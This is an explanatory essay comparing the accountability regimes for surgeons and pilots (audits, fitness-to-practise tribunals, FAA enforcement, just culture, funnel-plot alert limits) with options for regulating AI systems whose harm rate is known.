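# Holding AI systems to the accountability standards of surgeons and aviation when their harm rate is known

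## What it means to hold an AI system to a surgeon's standard

Professionals in surgery and commercial aviation expect some deaths, count them, and have rules for what happens next. Hospitals and medical regulators decide when to investigate a surgeon, when to limit the surgeon's work and when to end it. Aviation authorities do the same for pilots and, separately, for types of aircraft. AI systems now also make or shape decisions that injure people, including in medicine and on the roads, and for some of these systems someone knows roughly how often this happens. "A surgeon's standard" covers several rules, so whether it should apply to AI systems depends on which rule is meant.

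A competent surgeon loses patients at a predictable rate. Heart surgery carries an average risk of death of more than 2%, according to *Is it fair that a single bad outcome should label a surgeon*, an article from Understanding Uncertainty, a Cambridge statistics programme, so every heart surgeon expects some deaths in each monitoring period. In China, 450 of the 21,443 patients who had coronary bypass operations at leading centres between 2017 and 2020 died in hospital, or 2.1%, according to *An In-Hospital Mortality Risk Model for Patients Undergoing Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*. At that rate, a surgeon who does 150 bypasses a year should expect to lose about three patients, and nobody suspends the surgeon for it. In Britain, even a death count well above what chance would explain leads first to an investigation. A known death rate is therefore not enough by itself to remove a surgeon,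 and knowing that an AI system kills people does not settle what to do about the system either.

### Negligence, rate and fitness

Public argument tends to confuse three questions: whether someone handled a particular case negligently, whether the rate of harm over many cases is worse than it should be, and whether the practitioner or system is fit to continue. A dispute over Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is typical. After one of its cars ran over a cat in San Francisco, people shared an old slide, apparently from IBM, with the message that a computer can never be held accountable. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, answered that human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals in the same distance. That estimate may well be right, but it only addresses the rate of harm. It doesn't settle whether the car should have seen the cat people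 were complaining about, or whether the software has a fault that should be repaired before the cars go out again.

Courts decide negligence case by case. Alexi's *Gearhart v. United States* reproduces the standard California jury instruction from a 2016 federal case. Under that instruction, a medical practitioner is negligent only if they were less skilful, knowledgeable or careful than other reasonable practitioners would have been in similar circumstances. Neither a failed operation nor an error that was reasonable at the time is enough to prove negligence.

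Judging a surgeon's death rate means looking at all their operations. Auditors count the deaths over a year or more and compare the total with the number they would expect from that many operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were (*risk adjustment*). Slow transfers to intensive care, for example, can cause a bad rate even if no operation was negligent, and a surgeon can be negligent in one operation and still have an excellent rate.

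*How we assess and respond to fitness to practise concerns*, by the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, says the GMC assesses whether a doctor poses a "current and ongoing risk". Chambers' *GMC v Anjum*, a legal commentary on one doctor's case, notes that serious misconduct in the past does not automatically mean a doctor's fitness to practise is impaired now.

The three questions got different answers at St George's Hospital in London. NICOR, the national audit body for heart surgery, raised an alert over the hospital's unit twice, for the three years to March 2016 and the three years to March 2017, because its risk-adjusted survival was more than two standard deviations below the average of the 31 British units. The regulator of English hospitals then appointed an independent panel, which published its findings as NHS Improvement's *Independent Mortality Review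 of Cardiac Surgery at St George's* (2020). The panel read the notes of 202 patients who had died and judged that problems in care had at least probably contributed to 67 of the deaths. Those cases went to the coroner, who wrote in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Wilcox, 2022) that she had so far heard about 30 inquests and that the evidence supported the panel's criticisms in only one. (An inquest establishes how someone died but does not rule on civil liability, so its findings are relevant to negligence but don't settle it.) The GMC considered one of the surgeons, Marjan Jahangiri, and closed the matter in December 2021, having seen nothing that could call her fitness to practise into question. St George's University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Joint public statement regarding Professor Marjan Jahangiri* quotes that conclusion.

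Wilcox thought that the auditors had got even the rate wrong. She found that the audit data for 2013 to 2017 understated how ill the patients were, and that during 2014 the hospital was sending its least unwell patients to a private hospital, which left the harder cases in its own figures. On her account, the unit should never have been in alert. NHS England (2022) called her portrayal of the alerts inaccurate and defended the review, saying that a panel that reads case notes and a court that hears witnesses have different purposes and may reach different conclusions. A health minister, Lord Kamall, had already told the House of Lords that the review was not meant to find the cause of individual deaths or attribute blame (Parallel Parliament, *St George's University Hospitals Trust*, 2022). This distinction is fair, but it is somewhat hard to reconcile with the review's scoring of every death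 for how far poor care had contributed to it.

The panel acknowledged that it had limited information on the many patients who survived, and that knowing the outcome might have made it more inclined to criticise. Both cautions apply to AI. A harm rate cannot be calculated from records of harmful incidents alone, however many there are, because they do not count the cases that went well.

### The terms, on 100,000 cases

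Suppose an AI system handles 100,000 cases, errs in 1,000 of them and injures 50 people. Its *error rate*, the share of cases it gets wrong, harmfully or not, is 1%. Its *harm rate*, the share in which it injures or kills a person, is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If all the injuries come from errors, one error in twenty hurts somebody. In surgery, some harm occurs without error, since patients also die of recognised complications after good operations. One rate can change without the other. For example, an update that removed 500 harmless errors would halve the error rate without preventing any of the 50 injuries. A harm rate should also specify the kind of harm, because 50 bruises and 50 deaths would both give a rate of 0.05%.

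Whether 50 injuries per 100,000 cases is too many depends on the *comparator*, the benchmark for judging the harm rate. If human practitioners would injure 80 people in the same cases, the system does well by comparison. Another possible comparator is a *removal threshold*, a harm rate, fixed in advance, at which a system must be restricted or withdrawn. If a regulator had set that threshold at 40 per 100,000, the system would have crossed it despite being safer than human practitioners.

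*Withdrawal* takes a system out of service, temporarily or permanently. A *restriction* limits part of the work while the rest continues, and it can be a much better choice. If 40 of the 50 injuries occur among 10,000 cases of one difficult kind, the harm rate for those cases is 1 in 250. Barring the system from them would leave it handling the other 90,000 cases with 10 injuries, or 1 in 9,000. St George's restricted surgery in this way in August 2018. According to Wilcox, the barred work included repeat operations, double-valve operations and patients with a predicted risk of death above 5%, and only one surgeon could take on the more complex cases.

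The barred cases still need somebody to handle them. The *fallback* is whatever handles cases when a system stops, which may be a person, an older system, or nothing. If the fallback for all 100,000 cases is the practitioners who would injure 80, then withdrawing the system leads to 30 extra injuries. Wilcox made a similar claim about St George's. She wrote that the restrictions had cut the unit's capacity by 60%, and that diverting emergency patients to other hospitals had caused unnecessary deaths. NHS England replied that her report gave no detail of any patient harmed, and that the hospital had lifted the restrictions in April 2021, a year before she wrote. Nobody can say who was right without a count of deaths among the diverted patients and an estimate of how they would have fared at St George's.

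### What "known" can mean

A *developer*, the organisation that builds an AI system, can run it on test cases before release and count the failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a formal version of this. A public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs the system is meant to work on. A statistical test on samples from that range then gives an upper bound on the failure rate, without access to the system's internals. Levy and Perl argue that none of the major regulatory frameworks for AI, including the European Union's AI Act, sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, whereas aircraft designers must show that a function as critical as flight control fails no more than once in a billion hours.

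The developer and whoever certifies the test have this kind of knowledge. The *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use on people, has it only if the developer passes it on. The known rate is also the wrong one, or at least incomplete. A test can bound the 1,000 errors, but the 50 injuries depend on who the people are and whether anyone catches the mistake in time. The system may also behave differently in use than in testing. Levy and Perl cite work in which trivial changes to the form of a request moved leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%.

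Observing a system in use gives a better figure than testing it, because it counts injured people instead of failed test items, but someone has to collect the cases. British heart surgery has a national audit for that. No system yet tracks AI harms, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), so every reported total is a minimum. That claim is too broad, since companies running driverless cars in the United States have had to report crashes to the federal regulator since 2021. The same paper cites a meta-analysis of 151 audits of algorithms, which found roughly 8 to 10% of recommendations potentially harmful. This is not a harm rate, because it leaves out whether anyone was harmed. Knowledge of harms from use also tends to be scattered. If a system injures 50 people, each of them knows of one case and a hospital may know of three. Only the developer can see all 50, if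 its deployers report back.

A harm rate may also be unknown because a developer that could have measured it chose not to. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI, would treat a failure to carry out rigorous adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, as strong evidence that the developer breached its duty of care. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, lists bad assumptions and the concealment of information among the reasons organisations underestimate risk. There is a good case for treating a rate as known if the developer could have inferred it, since a rule that bound only developers who had measured their rate would reward others for not measuring. A court could then find that the developer should have foreseen injuries, but a regulator would still have no figure to compare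 with a threshold of 40.

A harm rate can be known without the person at risk knowing it. A bypass patient accepts a 2% chance of dying because heart disease is dangerous too, and agrees to the operation after hearing the odds. Much of the public's tolerance for a surgeon's death rate depends on patients agreeing in this way, but even surgical patients are sometimes given the wrong odds. The St George's panel described one patient to whom the hospital had quoted a 10–15% risk of death when the standard calculation gave 33.7%, and another whose consent form put the risk at 10% when the calculation gave 25%. The hospital had the means to know the risk, but the patients did not. Both died, and the panel thought the second might have decided against surgery if the hospital had given an accurate assessment.

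The person an AI system injures may not be one of its users. In 2018 an Uber test car under automated control failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle, and struck and killed her. She had not consented to the trial, which offered her no benefit to weigh against the risk. Prosecutors charged the car's safety driver with negligent homicide, although, as *Unsafe at any AUC* points out, the automated system had also failed to identify her.

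### The pilot and the aircraft type

Aviation treats pilots and aircraft separately. A pilot holds a personal licence and answers for personal conduct, whereas a design fault affects every aircraft of the same type. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges such a fault once the aircraft are in service. Engineers estimate how often the fault will occur over the remaining life of the fleet, multiply by the chance that an occurrence leads to disaster, and multiply again by the severity of the result. The AI example uses the same arithmetic, multiplying 1,000 errors by a one-in-twenty chance of injury to get 50 injuries.

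The FAA considers both the total risk across the fleet and the risk to an individual per hour of flight, because either can be unacceptable when the other is not. For the AI system, the corresponding figures are 50 people injured and an individual risk of 1 in 2,000, and only the first grows with use. At 100 million cases, the individual's risk is still 1 in 2,000, but the system injures 50,000 people, a number no surgeon comes near. Even so, no set figure grounds an aircraft type. The head of the FAA makes that decision, and the National Academies' committee, which observed that only an out-of-service aircraft is absolutely safe, thought it should stay that way.

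An AI system resembles both a practitioner and a piece of equipment. It makes judgements case by case, as a pilot does, but every copy of a given version runs the same software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes two American proposals from the autumn of 2026 that differ on this point. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has drafted a model state law that would license companies to deliver care through AI as a new kind of health care provider, and would measure them against a reasonably prudent human provider. The American Medical Association would authorise an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity, and specifies that this is not a licence to practise medicine. The 100,000 cases look like a practitioner's record under the first proposal and like the service history of a piece of equipment under the second.

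## What happens to a doctor or pilot after one harmful error

A doctor or pilot who makes a single harmful error usually faces an inquiry and perhaps some retraining. Regulators rarely end a career over one mistake, because they mainly want to know whether the person is a danger now.

### Inside the hospital

Suppose a surgeon removing a gallbladder mistakes the main bile duct for a smaller one and cuts it, seriously injuring the patient. Someone on the team files an incident report, and the hospital investigates what happened and why. Under NHS England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (2022), English hospitals investigate only to learn from the event, and leave blame, competence and legal liability to other procedures. American hospitals also send such cases to peer review, in which doctors from the same specialty read the notes and judge whether the treatment met the standard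 of care, much as a court does in a negligence case. If the reviewers think it did, the matter normally ends there, however badly the patient was harmed.

If the reviewers question whether the surgeon can provide safe care, the hospital can begin a *focused professional practice evaluation* without proof of fault. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, made this check standard. For a set period or number of cases, a colleague watches the surgeon operate, reads the notes or runs a simulation. A surgeon who does well, for example over the next ten gallbladder operations, returns to normal work. Hospitals also routinely evaluate newly appointed surgeons this way.

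The hospital can also limit the surgeon's *clinical privileges*, the hospital's permission to carry out particular procedures. For example, it might bar gallbladder surgery and allow everything else, a restriction in the sense used for St George's. The US Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects reviewers from damages claims if they made a reasonable effort to get the facts and gave the doctor notice and a fair hearing. They must also have reasonably believed that the action would further good care and that the facts warranted it. Reviewers can act before the hearing if waiting might put someone's health in imminent danger.

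Under the same Act, a hospital must report to the state medical board when it restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days or when a doctor resigns to escape an investigation. It need not report an evaluation that leaves the surgeon free to operate. Few cases seem to reach the board. The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* records 127 reports of discipline from hospitals and other peer review bodies, in a state with 155,303 licensed physicians. By the end of the year, the board had closed 41 of those cases, filed formal charges in one and left 85 undecided.

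### From the hospital to the regulator

In Britain, the *responsible officer*, a senior doctor who answers for the fitness of every doctor connected to the organisation, decides whether to refer a doctor to the General Medical Council (GMC). GMC guidance (2025) encourages these officers to investigate locally first. They should refer a clinical concern if it involves a serious departure from professional standards and either has aggravating features or poses a risk they are not confident of managing themselves. According to the GMC's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026), employers raised only 190 of the 13,465 concerns on which the regulator made a first decision in 2025, while members of the public raised 10,717.

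That first decision, *triage*, depends on whether the information raises a real question about the doctor's fitness to practise. The GMC opened a full investigation in 997 cases, or 7%. It has a shorter route for one-off clinical mistakes, in which staff obtain the medical records, an independent expert's opinion and the doctor's account before deciding whether to investigate. In a two-year trial of this route, the GMC closed 202 of 309 cases without a full investigation, including some in which the doctor had made a mistake but understood it and had taken steps to avoid repeating it.

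Under English case law, one mistake can amount to professional misconduct if it is "particularly grave". New guidance for tribunals uses "serious" instead, and a barrister writing for the chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) questioned whether that wording reflects the case it appears to come from. In California, *Business and Professions Code Section 2234* (2018) lists gross negligence and "repeated negligent acts", meaning at least two, among the grounds for discipline. A law firm's article, *Negligence as Basis for License Discipline*, cites a 1992 appeal court decision to explain that one act of ordinary negligence is not enough. The surgeon who cut the wrong duct through ordinary carelessness may therefore owe the patient damages without having committed a disciplinary offence in California.

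During an investigation, the GMC can ask an interim orders tribunal to restrict or suspend the doctor. The tribunal considers whether unrestricted practice in the meantime could endanger patients or the doctor, or seriously undermine public confidence. It doesn't decide whether the allegations are true. In 2025 it heard 350 new cases, imposed conditions in 229, suspended the doctor in 55 and made no order in 66. California's board obtained 30 interim suspension orders in 2024–25, none of them in its priority category for gross negligence or incompetence that had killed or seriously injured a patient.

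In Britain, after the GMC investigates a doctor, two *case examiners*, one medical and one lay, read the evidence together. They decide whether the GMC has a realistic prospect of proving that the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired badly enough to justify action on the doctor's registration. *GMC investigations*, a guide from the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, calls this the "realistic prospect" test. In 2025, case examiners made 679 decisions. They closed 309 cases with no action, sent 184 to a tribunal, gave 110 warnings and 16 letters of advice, and agreed 60 sets of *undertakings*, which are restrictions that the doctor accepts without a hearing.

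A tribunal then decides whether the alleged events happened, whether they mean that the doctor's fitness is impaired today, and what to do about it. British tribunals find facts on the balance of probabilities. The Medical Board of California must meet a higher standard, proving its case by "clear and convincing evidence to a reasonable certainty", according to its *Guidelines for Office of Administrative Hearing Proposed Decision Review* (2005).

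### What the tribunal weighs

The GMC assesses the risk a doctor poses now, so past harm counts mainly as evidence of that risk. Its *Decision making principles in fitness to practise (Doctors)* (2023, updated March 2026) makes the risk that the doctor will repeat the act the key consideration. A doctor can lower that risk by showing *insight*, an understanding of what went wrong and why it mattered, or *remediation*, which is retraining, supervision or other steps to remove the cause, with some evidence that they worked. A doctor who shows both is unlikely to face action on patient safety grounds, even if a patient came to harm.

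In comments on another health regulator's draft policy, the GMC (2025) also said that tribunals should give more weight to the risk a lapse created than to what happened to one patient, because a small lapse can kill a patient and a gross one can leave the patient unharmed. This is sensible for a single case, where the outcome is partly luck. An auditor reviewing hundreds of operations can judge by outcomes, because luck largely evens out over that many cases.

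As an exception, the GMC may act against a doctor who is no longer dangerous if the conduct was so serious that patients would otherwise trust the profession less. This applies mostly to sexual misconduct, dishonesty and crime. Around nine in ten tribunal cases in 2025 involved misconduct, criminal convictions or both, so the tribunal figures cover much more than clinical error.

Tribunals have chosen sanctions for doctors under new rules since 24 November 2025. Under the GMC's *Sanctions guidance* (2024), they began with the mildest option and moved up until they reached one that was sufficient. They now rate the doctor's risk to the public as lower, medium or higher and look up a range of sanctions for that type of case, according to *Sanctions overhaul for doctors* (Wiltshire, Anderson and Slack, 2025). There are eight types, including clinical concerns. For sexual misconduct, for example,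 the range runs from a suspension of up to six months at lower risk to erasure (removal from the register) at higher risk. A tribunal can go outside the range if it gives reasons.

A tribunal can suspend a doctor if conditions on their practice would not make them safe enough but they should be able to return, or if public confidence requires it. It may remove a doctor who caused serious harm from the medical register if neither conditions nor suspension would sufficiently reduce the risk of a repeat. It may also remove a doctor who persistently fails to see how serious the matter was. It cannot remove anyone for ill health alone.

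California law puts protecting the public ahead of rehabilitating the doctor, according to the Medical Board of California's *Manual of Model Disciplinary Orders and Disciplinary Guidelines* (2016). The manual's standard stay order revokes the doctor's licence, suspends the revocation and imposes probation for a number of years. The terms can include a clinical competence assessment, a colleague who monitors the practice, or a ban on particular procedures. A doctor who breaks them risks losing the licence.

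The two regulators' most recent annual figures, for cases of every kind, are as follows.

| Outcome | UK, 2025 | California, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence removed | 48 erasures | 38 revocations |
| Licence given up during the process | 27 voluntary erasures | 88 surrenders |
| Suspension | 68 | 6, with probation |
| Restriction | 67 sets of conditions or undertakings | 122 probation orders |
| Formal warning | 121 warnings | 98 public reprimands |

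Britain has 410,566 registered doctors, so California ends licences a little over four times as often per doctor, mostly by surrender. British tribunals suspend far more doctors. In both places the great majority of complaints lead to no sanction, and Oregon's figures look similar. The Oregon Medical Board (2025) closed 826 investigations in its last financial year and issued 53 orders and agreements.

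California also reports separate figures for quality of care, the category closest to the surgeon's case. The board received 4,588 complaints of gross negligence or incompetence and took 136 actions for it, some over complaints from earlier years. Those actions included 10 revocations, 34 surrenders and 56 probation orders without suspension. Only 12 disciplinary actions were for gross negligence or incompetence that caused death or serious injury. The figures show that Californian doctors seldom lose their licence over a harmful error, but not that the board is lenient, because many complaints have no merit.

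The process is also slow. British cases take nearly two years, and 180 had been open for at least three, according to the MDU, another defence organisation. A doctor with no interim order may continue treating patients during that time.

### The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee paediatrician in charge of his care, had recently returned from maternity leave. She mistook Jack's illness for a stomach infection, did not see the chest X-ray that pointed to pneumonia until hours after it was ready, and did not ask the consultant to examine him. She also briefly stopped his resuscitation because she confused him with another child, though this did not affect the outcome. A computer failure had delayed the blood results, she was covering for absent colleagues,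 and the consultant was away from the hospital until late afternoon.

In 2015 a jury convicted the doctor of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge gave her a suspended prison sentence. In 2017 a medical tribunal found that she had remedied her clinical failings and was no more likely than any other competent doctor to suddenly fall below standard. It still suspended her registration for 12 months because it held that the conviction had damaged public confidence.

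The GMC appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court erased her from the register. The judges thought the tribunal had used the hospital's failings to play down her guilt, even though the jury had convicted her after hearing about many of them. In August 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension in *Bawa-Garba v General Medical Council*. It reasoned that the jury had decided whether her conduct on one day was bad enough to be a crime, whereas the tribunal had to decide what the public needed in future and could consider the hospital's failings and her later record. Erasure was not automatic after such a conviction, and a court should overturn a tribunal's sanction only for an error of principle or a result outside the reasonable range. In 2019 a later tribunal let her return to work under conditions.

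Courts still defer to tribunals, even when the regulator wants a heavier sanction. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal dismissed appeals by the General Medical Council and the body that oversees it, and declined to replace a consultant surgeon's suspension with erasure from the medical register (Kingsley Napley, *Sanctions Guidance is not a score sheet*, 2026).

The Bawa-Garba case also made some doctors wary of writing down their mistakes, because many believed that prosecutors had used the written reflections from her training to convict her. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said that these were not in the evidence before the jury. Forty years earlier, aviation had faced the same reluctance to be open about mistakes.

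### Pilots

Suppose a private pilot lands too fast and runs off the end of the runway, and a passenger breaks a leg. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, looks for the cause and does not assign fault. The FAA separately decides what to do about the pilot.

Since 2015, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspectors have started with what is now called the Compliance Program (Order 8000.373) when a pilot deviates from the rules. If the deviation came from a simple mistake, a misunderstanding, a flawed procedure or rusty skills, and the pilot is willing to correct it, the inspector can settle the matter with counselling or extra training. The FAA then makes no finding that the pilot broke a rule. Pilots who acted intentionally or recklessly, or who won't do the training, face legal enforcement.

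Under 49 U.S.C. 44709, the FAA can re-examine a pilot at any time if it has a reasonable basis for questioning the pilot's competence, and a single bad landing can be enough. An inspector tests the relevant skills against the ordinary standard for the pilot's certificate. A pilot who passes keeps the certificate, and the FAA can suspend a pilot who refuses the test until he or she takes it and passes. The medical process is less direct. A surgeon may go through a competence assessment, but usually much later and as one piece of evidence among many.

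The same statute lets the FAA suspend or revoke a certificate if safety and the public interest require it. Under the FAA's enforcement manual, Order 2150.3C, a suspension for a fixed number of days is a penalty meant to deter. Revocation is for a pilot who is no longer qualified, because he or she lacks either the skill or the care, judgement and responsibility that the certificate demands. After a revocation, a pilot must generally wait a year and then qualify again from the start.

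Pilots can answer the charges before the FAA acts, and can then appeal to the NTSB. A judge hears the evidence afresh, and the FAA must prove its case on the balance of probabilities. The appeal normally puts the order on hold, so the pilot can keep flying. In an emergency the FAA can make the order effective at once, and the pilot then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether an emergency exists. The board must rule on that request within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. This is far quicker than the British medical process, to make up for taking away the pilot's livelihood before a hearing.

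### Why confession earns a pilot leniency

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

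The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme in 1976 and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names before sharing anything, and a federal regulation (14 CFR 91.25) bars the FAA from using the reports against pilots, except for information about accidents and crimes.

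A report can also spare the pilot a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. Advisory Circular 00-46 gives the conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime and no accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

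The FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it will not suspend the pilot's certificate or impose a fine. Because the finding goes on the pilot's record, the pilot cannot claim this protection again for five years.

The FAA gives up little in this exchange, because it would otherwise never have heard of most of these errors. In return, it learns about hazards such as the Dulles approach before they kill anyone. But the bargain excludes accidents, so it does not cover the pilot who overran the runway. Federal rules count an event as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, which includes a broken leg, or if the aircraft is substantially damaged. Aviation is most tolerant of admitted errors when nobody is harmed. An AI developer that cited this tolerance as a reason for leniency over injuries would be asking for more leniency than pilots get.

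### Honest error, risk-taking and recklessness

Safety specialists call the thinking behind these rules *just culture*. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set out the usual version for hospitals in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). Under this approach, the response to an error depends on what the person knew and chose, even when the injury is the same. For example, surgeons removing a gallbladder are supposed to clear the tissue until they can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder before cutting. A surgeon who does this carefully and still misreads the anatomy has made an honest error. Marx would console that surgeon and look for ways to make the mistake harder to repeat. Skipping the check because everyone in the unit skips it and nothing has ever gone wrong is *at-risk behaviour*, which calls for coaching and changing whatever rewards the shortcut. A surgeon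 who knew the anatomy was unclear and cut anyway to finish early was reckless and deserves punishment.

James Reason, a British psychologist, supplied much of the theory. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), he contrasted two ways of explaining accidents. In the person approach, errors come from forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and the remedies are discipline, retraining and urging people to take more care. In the system approach, people will always err, so the organisation needs layers of defence, and an accident happens when the gaps in several layers line up. Some gaps are *active failures* by people at the front line, and others are *latent conditions*, such as poor staffing or bad equipment, which managers and designers may have created years before. Reason objects to blaming individuals mainly on practical grounds, because the same circumstances tend to provoke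 the same error in different people. Removing one person leaves the next facing those circumstances.

Jack Adcock's death fits this account well, because removing Bawa-Garba from the medical register would not have repaired the computer system or provided a second senior doctor. But Reason's argument establishes only that the system needs repair. Critics point out that it doesn't show every practitioner is equally likely to make the same error.

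### Does this protect repeat offenders?

If a doctor makes one forgivable error a year for ten years, and each panel reviews a single event, finds an honest mistake and recommends training, nobody ever decides whether the doctor is safe. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, both prominent advocates of the system approach, acknowledged part of this problem in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009). They argued that hospitals should punish clinicians who persistently ignore reasonable safety rules, such as hand washing, and suggested temporarily suspending their privileges.

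*Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (2016), by David Studdert and colleagues, found that about 1% of US physicians accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims over ten years. After allowing for specialty, physicians with three paid claims were about three times as likely to have another as those with one. A 2019 study by the same group found that more than 90% of doctors with five or more paid claims were still in practice.

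State medical boards often take no action against doctors with repeated malpractice payments or hospital sanctions. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reported in 2007 that state boards had disciplined fewer than one in ten doctors with two or more malpractice payments, and only about a third of those with ten or more. In 2011 it found that 55% of doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their privileges had never faced any action by a state board. The second finding is more damaging because these doctors' own colleagues had already judged that something was wrong.

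Malpractice payments are weaker evidence. Insurers settle some claims they might have won, and many negligently injured patients never sue. Payment rates also differ greatly by specialty. In 2024–25 the Medical Board of California received 14 settlement reports in neurological surgery, which has 761 certified physicians in the state, and 7 in paediatrics, which has 13,581. That is about 18 per 1,000 neurosurgeons and 0.5 per 1,000 paediatricians. If all the neurosurgeons were equally good and payments occurred at random at that rate, about 11 of them would have two or more in ten years. Among the paediatricians, the expected number is less than one. A rule that called in every doctor with two payments would therefore include a fair number of blameless neurosurgeons, while a second payment against a paediatrician would warrant close scrutiny.

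Aviation has a milder form of the same weakness. When an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed in Texas in 2019, killing three people, the NTSB found that the first officer had a long history of failed training and had concealed some of it from the airline. Earlier employers had dealt with the failures one at a time. The NTSB also criticised the FAA for being slow to set up a shared database of pilots' records, which would have let Atlas see the failures together.

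All of this is compatible with just culture, which was always meant to allow action against people who keep making the same mistake. California's rule on repeated negligent acts and the five-year limit on a pilot's protection both allow this. But to distinguish repeated mistakes from bad luck, someone has to have the records of all of a practitioner's cases and know how many bad outcomes a competent colleague would have had with the same patients.

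## How a surgeon's death rate triggers review and restriction

British heart surgeons keep records of this kind largely because of a scandal over children's operations at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. A public inquiry under Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died there after open-heart surgery between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit, a death rate about twice the national one. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, had collected figures and warned colleagues for years. Kennedy's report described Bristol as "awash with data" that should have prompted questions from the late 1980s, but nobody was clearly responsible for comparing the unit with others and acting on the results. The GMC struck off one of the surgeons and the hospital's chief executive, who was also a doctor.

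In 2005 the Guardian obtained the death rates of named heart surgeons under freedom of information law and printed them. The NHS began publishing results for individual surgeons from ten national audits in 2013, according to Mersey and West Lancashire Teaching Hospitals' *Consultant Outcomes Publication (COP)*.

### Working out how many deaths to expect

Auditors first collect the outcome of every eligible operation over a fixed period, which for individual heart surgeons was three years. They then use a statistical model to estimate each patient's chance of dying, based on facts known before the operation, such as age, sex, the severity of the disease and other illnesses. British heart auditors have used a version of EuroSCORE, a European risk calculator. The expected number of deaths is the sum of these chances across all of a surgeon's patients.

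Suppose a surgeon does 300 operations, the patients' predicted risks add up to 9 expected deaths, and 11 patients die. Dividing 11 by 9 gives 1.22, so deaths were 22% above expectation. Multiplying 1.22 by a national average death rate of 2% gives a risk-adjusted rate of 2.4%, below the raw rate of 3.7%. Statisticians recommended this calculation in *Detection and management of outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017), guidance from the Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP), which commissions national audits for England and Wales.

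The model can correct only for what hospitals record, and hospitals may record the same patient differently. According to *Unit and Outcome Data*, a page from the Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery (SCTS), the surgeon-level figures counted planned and urgent heart operations but left out emergencies. If one surgeon declines to operate and a colleague goes ahead a day later, it is unclear whether the operation was an emergency. The same death could therefore count against a surgeon in one hospital but not in another. SCTS put ten such scenarios to its members and then recommended tighter definitions. The coroner's complaint that the audit had understated how ill St George's patients were also concerned how patients were recorded.

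A model can also adjust for too much. HQIP's *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance* (2025), the current version, lists socio-economic status and ethnicity among the factors auditors are likely to include. The statisticians behind the earlier guidance had warned that adjusting for these factors may mask inequality. If poorer patients die more often because hospitals in general treat them worse, a model that adjusts for poverty will count those extra deaths as expected rather than as a sign of poor care.

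The expected rate is often the average across all surgeons or hospitals, although HQIP also lets auditors use a fixed standard based on research or clinical judgement. An audit that uses the average can identify a surgeon who does worse than colleagues, but it can't show whether all of them are doing badly.

### Where the alert and alarm limits fall

Some surgeons will lose more patients than expected through bad luck, so auditors allow a margin. They usually show it on a *funnel plot*, which has the number of operations along the bottom and the death rate up the side, with a dot for each surgeon or hospital. The limits on either side of the expected rate narrow towards the right, because luck matters less over more operations. In numbers of deaths, the limits are:

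n × p ± k × √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of operations, p is the expected death rate, and k is 2 for an alert and 3 for an alarm. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of deaths typically varies by chance. Dividing the limits by n converts them to death rates.

For 300 operations with an expected death rate of 2%, the expected number of deaths is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. Two standard deviations above 6 is just under 11, so an alert begins at 11 deaths. Three standard deviations above is just over 13, so an alarm begins at 14.

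| Operations | Expected deaths at 2% | Alert begins at | Alarm begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5 deaths (5.0%) | 7 deaths (7.0%) |
| 300 | 6 | 11 deaths (3.7%) | 14 deaths (4.7%) |
| 1,000 | 20 | 29 deaths (2.9%) | 34 deaths (3.4%) |

Risk adjustment moves these limits. The surgeon with 9 expected deaths would not reach an alert until about the fifteenth death, so 11 deaths would not trigger one. With very large numbers of cases, the limits become so tight that a difference too small to matter to patients can trigger an alarm.

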